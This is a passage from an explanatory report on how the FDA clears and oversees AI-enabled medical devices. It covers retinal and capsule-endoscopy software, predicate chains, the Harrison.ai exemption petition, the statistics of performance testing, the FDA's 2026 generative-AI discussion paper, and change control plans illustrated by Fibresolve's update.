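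An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory set of images, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons, including a difference in the reference standard. In the laboratory, experts set the standard by looking at the same photographs as the software, so neither could detect disease outside the frame. In the trial, the reference photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's. The laboratory result alone would have made the software look much better than it was in use, which is a strong argument for prospective trials.

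The FDA's decision also created a device type, the retinal diagnostic software device, whose special controls are set out in federal regulation 21 CFR 886.1100 (reproduced by Innolitics). Every maker of such a device must test the software against a thorough analysis of what could go wrong and supply clinical data on its accuracy under the expected conditions of use. The maker must also have a training program for the people who take the photographs, and evidence that they can use the device properly afterward. The label must describe the clinical tests.

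Competitors could now use the 510(k) pathway. RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II* lists clearances for two competing devices, AEYE-DS (November 2022 and April 2024) and a version of EyeArt (June 2023), and for an updated IDx-DR (June 2022). AEYE-DS has nearly the same indication as the original IDx-DR: finding more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it. The FDA cleared another competing device, iPredict-DR, on July 2, 2026.

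These companies had a cheaper route than IDx, but they couldn't rely on its trial alone because the special controls required clinical data on their own products. The rule does not require every maker to enroll 900 patients, so the evidence for one device may still be much weaker than for another, and a buyer has to compare the studies.

### Software for capsule endoscopy

On November 30, 2026, the FDA published a final order that puts software for analyzing capsule endoscopy in class II. In this procedure, the patient swallows a capsule containing a camera that films the digestive tract. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) notes that the classification had applied since December 12, 2023, and that the order wrote it into the regulations. The same day, the FDA published a similar order for software that predicts how tissue responds to ablation (destroying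 diseased tissue on purpose), a classification that also dates from December 2023. Neither order authorized a new product, so neither should be counted as one.

The 2023 decision was a De Novo for NaviCam ProScan, software from the Chinese company Ankon Technologies. ProScan marks images that may show a lesion in the small bowel so that a doctor can review the video faster. According to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN230027)*, the main study included 133 patients with suspected bleeding at seven European centers. Doctors read each video without ProScan, and then doctors at another center read it with the software. A board of experts decided which patients had a significant lesion.

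The board found lesions in 105 patients. Doctors identified 83 of these patients without ProScan and 98 with it. Average reading time fell from about 34 minutes to under 4.

The study leaves some doubts despite these impressive figures. All the doctors had read more than 500 capsule videos, and the FDA warns that beginners might rely on the software too much. Five of the 22 readers also sat on the expert board. Ankon had trained the software only on Asian patients, and nobody recorded the race of the patients in the European study. According to ProScan's label, doctors should review the entire video carefully, but it is hard to see how they could have done that in 4 minutes when the usual reading took 34.

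The study did not measure how ProScan performed without a doctor. In an earlier test on 218 patients, the software alone wrongly flagged 56 of the 89 who had no lesion, a specificity of 37 percent. In the European study, doctors dismissed every false alarm.

The FDA dealt with part of this uncertainty through the special controls. Test data must come from different sites than the training data, and the company must report accuracy for relevant groups of patients and for the software alone. The labels must warn against over-reliance. The company must also study the device after sale, unless the FDA decides the evidence from before sale is enough. Ankon could start selling ProScan at once, but it had to run such a study.

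That study has been slow. The FDA issued a corrected order on December 16, 2024, a year after the original decision, to clarify its requirements. The order gave Ankon 30 days to submit a study plan and 24 months from the plan's approval to enroll all the patients. Even if the FDA approved the plan within the 60 days it expected, enrollment could run until February 2027, more than three years after ProScan reached the market.

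Deep Capsule, a later product of this type, took the 510(k) route. The FDA received the submission on March 5, 2025 and cleared the device 372 days later, on March 12, 2026. ProScan's De Novo took 242 days. The retinal devices followed the same pattern, with 220 days for iPredict-DR's 510(k) and 89 for IDx-DR's De Novo. These totals include time the companies spent preparing answers, and four devices can't establish a trend, but they do show that a company can't assume the 510(k) will always be faster.

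### Chains of predicates

ProScan and IDx-DR each started a device type with new clinical evidence. Many other AI-enabled devices belong to longer chains, in which each device was cleared by comparison with an older one, called its predicate. In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these chains for devices cleared from 2019 through 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. The software's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology.

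Those figures describe an early period. More AI-enabled devices are now available to serve as predicates, and Scaida's predicate was another AI program. But even with an AI predicate, a 510(k) compares a device with its predicate and not with the first device in the chain, so small differences can add up from one clearance to the next.

Suppose the FDA accepted any device whose sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If the first device had a sensitivity of 92 percent, the fifth one after it could have 82 percent, even though each device was close to its predicate. The FDA has no such fixed margin, but a hospital could not rule out this kind of decline from a summary like Scaida's, which gives no accuracy figures for the predicate. A device's task can shift in the same way, from displaying an image to measuring something on it to marking what looks abnormal.

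Special controls are the best protection against this. They apply to every device of a type, however far removed it is from the first, and a company can't satisfy them by citing its predicate's results. A maker of retinal software needs clinical data on its own product, and a maker of capsule software needs test data from sites it did not use in training. Many companies also set a fixed accuracy goal, as mlHealth 360 did for Scaida, which keeps the standard from dropping from one generation to the next.

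However, the controls for capsule software specify what a company must measure but set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the results are good enough. Controls are also less effective for general-purpose imaging software, whose makers usually don't submit results for particular clinical tasks. Differences are therefore less likely to accumulate with a product that has a narrow purpose and demanding special controls than with one that only improves images.

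### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let some companies skip the 510(k). Its petition covered triage software and three kinds of detection and diagnosis software. A company that already had a clearance could have sold further products without a new submission if it monitored them after sale, disclosed information about them and trained their users. The special controls would still have applied, and companies could have kept using the ordinary 510(k).

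Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that regulation is holding back a technology the United States needs. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says AI assists with only about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country, far less than in Europe or Asia. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition also argued that the FDA already had the legal power to act, having granted partial exemptions in 2018.

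The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed to the petition. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, said the existing system filters out algorithms that could harm patients, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The American College of Radiology (ACR) agreed with the petition that monitoring, transparency and training are necessary. ACR members who answered its request for views expected most companies to act in good faith but were wary of an exemption and wanted patient safety to come first.

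The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes its reasons. The agency said that a past clearance, which shows that one device was equivalent to another, doesn't show that the company will develop its next device competently, since a new disease can call for different data, experts and reference standards. The petition would also have let companies judge whether their monitoring plans matched the risk, with no way for the FDA to evaluate the plans.

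Harrison.ai had claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA answered that when software marks a suspicious spot on a screening mammogram, for example, the doctor often can't tell whether the software is right without a biopsy, so the patient has already had the procedure by the time anyone discovers a false alarm.

The agency's most telling evidence came from its review of all the devices it had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. It had put every one of those submissions on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software.

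This is good evidence against treating a first clearance as a license for later products, but weaker evidence that the reviews prevented harm. The FDA eventually cleared all of these devices, and it can put a submission on hold because the company described its methods badly or because the software was inaccurate. Harrison.ai's figures also don't account for reasons unrelated to the FDA that hospitals may use little AI, such as cost or the difficulty of connecting it to their other systems.

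The first Trump administration had proposed a broader exemption in January 2021 that included AI software. The Biden administration dropped it that April, saying its predecessor had published it "without adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. In its 2026 letter, the FDA suggested that companies get some of the flexibility they want from predetermined change control plans, which let them make agreed changes to a cleared device without a new submission.

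## Testing the device for the submission

In its reply to Harrison.ai, the FDA pointed to problems with companies' performance tests. For most AI software, these tests are the main evidence about the device itself. Companies rely mostly on stand-alone tests, in which the software analyzes a set of cases without a clinician, and on reader studies, in which clinicians interpret cases with and without the software.

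### Stand-alone tests and reader studies

For a stand-alone test, a company collects cases, has experts establish the right answer for each, runs the software and counts how often its answers match the experts'. mlHealth 360 tested Scaida this way. Such a test is fairly cheap because the company can use stored scans. It also suits triage software better than most other software, because a radiologist will later read every scan.

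A reader study takes more work. In a common design, several clinicians read every case twice, once with the software and once without, with some weeks in between so that they forget the case. Half of them start with the software, so that practice doesn't favor either condition. Researchers can then compare each clinician's readings with and without the software to see whether most clinicians improved or only one or two.

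Stand-alone results can't predict how well a clinician and the software will perform together. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 tumors and the software finds 85. Together they could find all 100 if they never miss the same tumor, but at most 85 if the radiologist also misses the 15 that the software misses. The radiologist may also dismiss the software's correct marks, or search less carefully because the software is there, and together they could then find fewer than 80.

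Some reader studies don't isolate the effect of the software. In the main study of ProScan, the capsule endoscopy software, one group of doctors did the readings with it and another did them without it, so some of the gain may have come from differences in skill between the groups.

### Choosing the cases

If 2 percent of patients have a condition, a company would need about 5,000 consecutive patients to find 100 with it. Companies therefore usually add positive cases, which is why bleeds were so common in Scaida's test set. This doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity as long as the added cases resemble the ones hospitals see.

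The cases in a test set often differ from those the device will meet in use. Suppose that software finds 95 percent of large bleeds but only 60 percent of small ones. Its sensitivity is 88 percent in a test set where 80 percent of the bleeds are large, but 77.5 percent in a hospital where half of them are. A company can end up with an easy test set without meaning to, such as by searching old reports for clear diagnoses or leaving out blurred scans. Readers of the results should check how the company found its cases and which ones it excluded.

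The test cases also have to be independent of the training data. A patient whose scans are in the training set shouldn't have any in the test set, because even different scans of one patient can share features that the model has learned. Developers can also spoil a test set by adjusting the model after each disappointing result, which gradually fits it to those cases even though they never train on them.

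Software can work badly for one group of patients even when its overall results are good. Suppose it finds the bleeds in 90 of 100 patients, 80 of whom were scanned on one company's machines and 20 on another's. It could have found 76 of the 80 (95 percent) but only 14 of the 20 (70 percent). Reporting each group separately would show the difference, but results from small groups are imprecise. For 14 of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 85 percent. A summary that reports similar accuracy in men and women, or in younger and older patients, is reassuring only if each group was large.

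### Performance goals and sample size

A performance goal is the minimum result that a company sets before the test, such as mlHealth 360's 80 percent for the lower end of each confidence interval. Under a goal of this kind, the number of cases matters as much as the score. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the two ends as:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For sensitivity, n is the number of people with the condition, p is the share of them the software flagged, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The table shows the intervals the formula gives for two imaginary tests with the same sensitivity and for Scaida, whose published interval matches the calculated one.

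| Test | Bleeds found | Sensitivity | 95 percent interval | Lower end above 80 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger imaginary test | 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6–94.5% | Yes |
| Smaller imaginary test | 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6–95.7% | No |
| Scaida | 163 of 188 | 86.7% | 81.1–90.8% | Yes |

The smaller test fails even though its score is higher than Scaida's, because 50 bleeds are too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 80 percent. Software with a true sensitivity of 90 percent would meet the goal in about 80 percent of tests with 100 bleeds, but in only about 43 percent of tests with 50. A company that tests fewer cases to save money therefore risks failing with a good product.

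Scaida passed narrowly. By the same formula, it needed to find at least 162 bleeds, so two more misses would have made it fail. Its specificity was just as close to the limit: 94 of the 106 scans without a bleed went unflagged, and 92 would not have been enough. The result supports the claim that sensitivity and specificity are both above 80 percent on cases like these. It gives much less support to a sales claim of "87 percent sensitivity", because the true figure could be 82 percent.

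A goal means little unless the company fixes both the goal and the software before the test. Software with a true sensitivity of exactly 80 percent would pass about one test in 40 by luck. If a company tested 20 such versions, each on 100 new bleeds, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 percent. A reader who saw only the successful test could not know about the other 19.

It also matters whether the goal applies to the estimate alone or to its whole confidence interval. For IDx-DR's sensitivity, only the estimate had to exceed 85 percent, while for mlHealth 360 the whole interval had to exceed a lower figure. No formula can determine whether 80 or 85 percent is good enough. A device with 80 percent sensitivity misses one in five patients who have the condition, which may be tolerable if a radiologist still reads every scan but dangerous if nobody does.

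### From the test to the hospital

Because positive predictive value falls as a condition gets rarer, software that passes can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, and compare a test set in which half the patients have the condition with a hospital where 2 percent do:

| Per 1,000 patients | Test set, 50 percent with the condition | Hospital, 2 percent with the condition |
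|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | About 16% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, but in the hospital about five of every six flags are wrong. A buyer should therefore recalculate the positive predictive value with the hospital's own figures.

Even a corrected figure wouldn't show what happens once the software is in use. Medical Device Network reports that companies evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly with stored data or fixed benchmarks. According to the article, the FDA considers these methods useful as a baseline but not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions.

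How much time triage software saves depends partly on a department's workflow. A flag saves time only if scans are waiting and a radiologist notices it. In a department that reads every emergency scan within five minutes, even perfect triage software would save little time.

Clinicians may also rely on the output differently than they did in the study. Readers in a study know that someone is checking their answers and quickly learn that many of the cases are positive, so they may stay more alert than on an ordinary night shift. In practice, doctors may start to ignore the software after months of false alarms, or stop checking it after months of good results.

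Neither kind of test measures patient outcomes. Reading a head scan faster helps a patient only if treatment then starts sooner and the earlier treatment improves the outcome.

### The 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI submissions, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers what a company should submit and how it should manage the device over its lifetime. Appendices discuss usability testing and give examples of a 510(k) summary and a model card, a short standard description of a model and its performance. If companies adopted the model card format, buyers could compare products more easily.

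The FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation" and had not finalized it as of October 2, 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

RAPS reported that the American College of Radiology objected that the draft encourages companies to monitor their devices after sale but doesn't require it, and that it doesn't clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. Monitoring matters because accuracy tests before sale leave many questions unanswered. The American Medical Association's response was largely positive.

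### Why open-ended output is harder to test

The arithmetic so far works only for software that gives one of a few possible answers. Scaida either flags a scan or doesn't, so anyone with the reference standard can count its errors. Generative AI is harder to score because it produces new text, images or other content.

FDA slides illustrate this with software that writes reports on chest X-rays. In the example, a clinician's report on a patient who had recently become more short of breath said that trapped fluid around the right lung and a chronic lung disease were both unchanged. The software might describe the fluid correctly but leave out the lung disease, or mention a nodule that isn't there. It might also word a correct finding so vaguely that doctors disagree about what it means. An evaluator has to decide how much each of these differences matters, and can't judge whether "unchanged"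 is correct without an earlier image.

Generative AI devices are also hard to test because they can receive so many different inputs. If a patient could give just 10 different replies at each of five points in a conversation with a chatbot, there would be 100,000 possible conversations. Many generative models can also give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next. The FDA acknowledged in an August 2026 discussion paper that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may not be practical for such devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

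Another weakness of published test questions is that the enormous amount of text used to train a general-purpose model may include them and their answers, so a high score may reflect memorization. A company that uses someone else's model often can't check this, because it doesn't know what the training data contained.

At a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, Aldo Badano described three ways to evaluate generative AI, according to the FDA's summary. Benchmarking tests the model on standard datasets and can be done on a large scale. In expert evaluation, clinicians judge the model's answers, which is slower and more expensive. In model-based evaluation, another AI model judges the answers, which is fast, but the company must show that this second model is reliable.

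Companies can avoid some of these difficulties by restricting what the generative model does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025, as a language model that handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. A company can test such a protocol much as it would test older software. If UpDoc was already on sale, it contradicts MedTech Dive's report, published after the discussion paper, that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

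### Assessing software like a clinician

The FDA (2026) published its discussion paper on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The paper's central idea is to assess competency, with an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Medical boards test doctors on a range of skills rather than on every patient they might meet, and hospitals then watch them work.

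How much evidence a company needed would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Among the FDA examples Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, but advising someone whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Software that independently prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection would rank as lower risk than software that independently ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't lower its risk.

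The company would first run tests outside the clinic. The FDA groups them into three areas, plus a fourth for software that takes actions:

| Area | What the company would test | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Response to emergencies, limits on the software's role, handling of uncertainty | False reassurance, sending everyone to the emergency department, refusing reasonable questions |
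| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering of information, calculations, communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early, a wrong dose for a patient with poor kidney function |
| Generalizability | Consistency across repeated runs, rephrased questions and groups of patients | A different answer when the same facts come in another order, worse results for people with some accents |
| Taking actions | Planning, response to errors in other software, stops for human approval | An irreversible step without a human check |

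The company would have to test the finished product, not just the general-purpose model inside it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) explains that the model's instructions, the documents it can search, its safeguards and the user interface can all change how the device performs. The model's excellent score on medical exam questions would therefore be weak evidence of how well the device performs.

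The next step, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, would check the product in conditions closer to real use. Innolitics lists five methods, from the least demanding to the most:

1. Run the software on stored data from real patients.
2. Run it in a working clinic but hide its output from the staff (shadow deployment).
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
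5. Follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment is an attractive compromise because it tests the software on ordinary patients and messy data without putting the patients at risk. But it can't show how doctors or patients respond to the output, because they don't see it.

A sample of skills is about all that anyone can test, in a clinician or a language model. An exam works for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones, and because doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision. A language model may pass a difficult exam and then fail on a simple question with unusual wording. The proposed tests check for this weakness directly by using repeated runs and rephrased questions, so a buyer may learn more from them than from a high score for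 medical knowledge.

The FDA left open what standard the software should meet. According to WSGR, the options include a conventional reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, and the performance of clinicians in ordinary practice. The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none. The choice could decide whether a product passes. A chatbot that is less accurate than a specialist might still help people who would wait six months to see one, but that accuracy wouldn't justify using it in a clinic where the specialist is available. For software that advises doctors, the FDA suggests that the test should perhaps cover the doctor and the software together, as in a reader study.

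Judging thousands of free-text answers is expensive, and the FDA is open to a language model acting as judge if it is independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics welcomes this, and suggests that experts could grade 1,000 reports and use them to prepare a model that grades the other 9,000. This would save money, but the judge could miss the same errors the device makes, even if another company built it, because language models learn from much of the same text. Experts would need to check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it had passed. Innolitics sells help with building such judges, so it has a commercial interest in their use.

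### Evidence before or after sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Companies could repeat the original tests on a schedule and after changes to the model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or check whether performance declines as patients and data change.

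Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software at one moment and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The point about testing one version is strong for generative AI, because the developer of the underlying model may change it after the study without the device company's involvement.

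But monitoring finds problems only after patients have encountered them, and rare ones are easy to miss. If software gives one dangerous answer in every 1,000 conversations, clinicians who review 300 conversations have about a 26 percent chance of seeing one. They would need to review about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance, and they would have to recognize the error without knowing what later happened to the patient. The FDA would also have to make companies monitor on time, and the study it required of ProScan's maker has been slow. Monitoring can therefore replace evidence about uncommon settings and later versions better than it can replace a first demonstration that the software is safe.

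The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the more detailed industry responses is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, supports considering both independence and consequences. However, it wants the FDA to use the resulting risk rating only to decide what evidence and safeguards a device needs, not as a new way to assign devices to classes or pathways. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around them.

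The Chamber rejects broad claims of "competency", which it thinks would imply that software has human-like abilities. It would rather have companies show how well a device performs each task it is meant to do, where it is unreliable and what they have done about it. The FDA's proposed tests also break performance into separate tasks, so the two disagree less than the wording suggests. But a hospital may trust a device described as "competent" with tasks that nobody tested. A list of tasks and error rates would make those gaps easier to see.

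The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It points out that information to discuss at a later appointment is much less dangerous than advice to change a medication immediately. This distinction is fair, but patients are usually less able than doctors to recognize a wrong answer, and the FDA's paper gives that as a reason the same output may carry more risk for a patient.

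The FDA's powers over generative AI are still disputed. After the November 2024 meeting, the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Some legal experts now question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, as Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's web page for the paper, states that the paper doesn't address whether the ideas fit within existing law. A 510(k) applicant still has to show substantial equivalence before sale, so the FDA can't wait for the monitoring data before deciding whether a device meets that standard.

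The paper isn't draft guidance and doesn't change what companies must submit. Taylor reports that the FDA plans to write draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027. Companies that apply before then will have to agree on test plans with reviewers case by case, so a hospital can't assume that two cleared generative products faced the same tests.

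## Updating a model after clearance

The tests in a submission apply to one version of the software. After clearance, a company may want to retrain the model on more scans, make it work with a new scanner or fix a bug. It has three options:

| Option | When the company can use it | What the FDA reviews before release |
|---|---|---|
| Document the change internally | The change couldn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness and isn't a major change in intended use | Nothing |
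| File a new 510(k) | The change is too significant for internal documentation alone | The changed device |
| Follow a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) | The change would otherwise need a new 510(k), but an authorized plan covers it | The plan, but not the new version's test results |

### When a change needs a new 510(k)

Federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The company first judges whether a change meets this standard. The FDA admits in guidance reproduced by Innolitics that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. To help companies make this judgment for software, it issued *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

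Under a 2016 draft of that guidance, according to RAPS, a company usually wouldn't need a new 510(k) for an update that only strengthens cybersecurity or returns the device to its cleared specifications. It probably would need one if the change could create a hazard, require a new safeguard or affect how the device works clinically.

If mlHealth 360 fixed a security flaw in Scaida without changing how the software analyzes scans, the company could document the fix and release it without a new 510(k). Retraining the model to find smaller bleeds would probably require a new 510(k), because even a change meant as an improvement can cause new errors. That clearance would add another entry to the FDA's list, although hospitals would see the same product.

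Under the 2016 draft, a company had to compare the changed device with the version in its most recent 510(k), according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016). Small losses from successive updates therefore count together, whereas they can add up unnoticed along a chain of predicates. A company that files should also describe earlier changes that needed no submission, according to AGG's *When Is a Software Change Really a Change That Requires FDA Review* (2016).

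### The law on change control plans

The FDA authorized the first PCCPs as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the device law (U.S. Code, *§ 360e–4*). The FDA's industry webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that submitting a plan is optional and that the section covers every kind of device.

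The FDA can clear a plan with a 510(k) only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak model cleared by promising to improve it. The device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include performance standards, labeling, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

Section 515C also requires a competitor using the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. This keeps unreviewed updates out of the chain of predicates. But if the maker later gets a new 510(k) for the updated device, that version can become a predicate. When reviewing that 510(k), the FDA looks at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to reassess whether the earlier planned changes were adequate.

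### What goes into a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It says how often the company expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the results that the new version must achieve.
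- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA issued the latest version of this guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It keeps the three parts, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

A plan can cover better accuracy, new sources of the same kind of data, or better performance for a group of patients within the approved use. The 2024 guidance gives hypothetical examples of where the limits lie:

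| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim that it predicts instability in advance |
| Software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions | Use on phones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
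| Triage software for misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Flagging collapsed lungs, even with the same accuracy |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

As the ventilator example shows, a change must be on the list and the company must also test it in the agreed way. If a new version fails for a reason the company can't resolve, the company should record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

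### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, from the California company IMVARIA, analyzes chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors use it as an aid before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy. In 2024, the FDA granted its De Novo request, which included a PCCP.

The first version used only the CT scan. IMVARIA then added a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can forcefully breathe out). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The protocol required the new version to meet the original accuracy goals and to show that it wasn't worse than the old one by 10 percentage points or more.

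| | Goal | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, but both confidence intervals include zero, so the study is much stronger evidence that the update did no serious harm than that it helped. On the thin-slice diagnostic scans for which Fibresolve is intended, the new version found 23 of 40 cases and the old one 22. Both versions had a sensitivity of only about 12 percent in patients whose lung capacity was still above 75 percent of the predicted value.

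The 10-point margin is also generous. If a device that detects 41 percent of cases dropped to 31 percent, it would miss about a quarter of the patients it used to detect.

The comparison used the same patients for both versions, so differences between patients can't explain the result. But IMVARIA had collected these cases from records dating from 2005 to 2018 at only two US centers. Testing one update after another on the same patients can also make a test set unreliable, and the FDA asks companies in its guidance how they will prevent this. The software's developers also wrote the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

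If version 2 had failed, IMVARIA would have had to keep version 1 in use. Version 1 is still used for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300, so a hospital that rarely has this measurement would benefit little from the update.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers of any device with a plan use the labeling to tell users about the plan and warn them that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe the change, the data behind it and the current performance. Fibresolve users would need to know about the new inputs and when the software falls back on the old model.

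### Faster updates, less public evidence

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among the 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 17 percent. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The 2024 figure can't be applied to the whole FDA list, which includes many devices authorized before the 2022 law. The count also doesn't show how much change the plans allow. One might allow a new scanner, and another a redesigned model like Fibresolve's.

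The main argument for PCCPs is that they speed up updates. A surgeons' society white paper, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated submissions could delay improvements that would benefit patients. If a company's software works poorly on a new scanner that its plan covers, the company could retrain the software, run the agreed tests and release the fix without paying another fee or waiting for the FDA.

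Plans also commit the company to a standard before it sees an update's results. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one, so that a series of small losses in performance doesn't go unnoticed.

The weakness is that the company runs the tests and decides whether the update passed. As a partial safeguard, the FDA can refuse to clear a plan if the company's record of poor quality control suggests a potentially serious risk to health, but it doesn't check each result before release.

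The public sees even less. The FDA recommends that the public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the required performance. The company writes this summary before making the changes, so the summary can't include results for later versions. Those results should appear in the updated labeling. IMVARIA also published its comparison in a journal, which makes Fibresolve easier to judge than a device whose maker updates only the labeling.

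An update can also make a hospital's own tests out of date. Suppose a new version raises sensitivity from 88 to 91 percent on the scanners that produced 95 percent of the test cases, but lowers it from 88 to 70 percent on the other scanners. Overall sensitivity rises to about 90 percent, so the update may pass. A hospital that uses one of the less common scanners would then have much worse software, even if it had tested the old version carefully.

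A buyer should therefore ask whether a device has a PCCP and request a copy of the planned changes and performance requirements. The contract should require notice before each update, results for the hospital's type of scanner, and a version number on every output. The FDA's guidance also mentions letting users decline an update and restoring an earlier version. Both would be worth including, since a hospital can't retest software that changes without warning.

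### Why most models don't learn in use

Companies generally lock their medical AI models after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after sale. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until the company releases an update, so it doesn't learn from each patient it sees.

One practical obstacle to continuous learning after clearance is that a model needs the right answer to learn from a new scan, and three neuroradiologists won't label every head CT in a busy hospital. The software could learn from the radiologist's report instead, but its flag may have influenced the radiologist, so training on the report could reinforce the software's own mistakes. A model that changed every day would also need daily testing, and it might start making different errors from the ones doctors had learned to recognize.

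Regulation adds to the cost of updating a model. A significant change needs a new FDA submission unless it falls within a change plan the agency has already authorized, and a plan covers only changes that the company can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of approving changes often lead manufacturers to sell fixed models in Europe.

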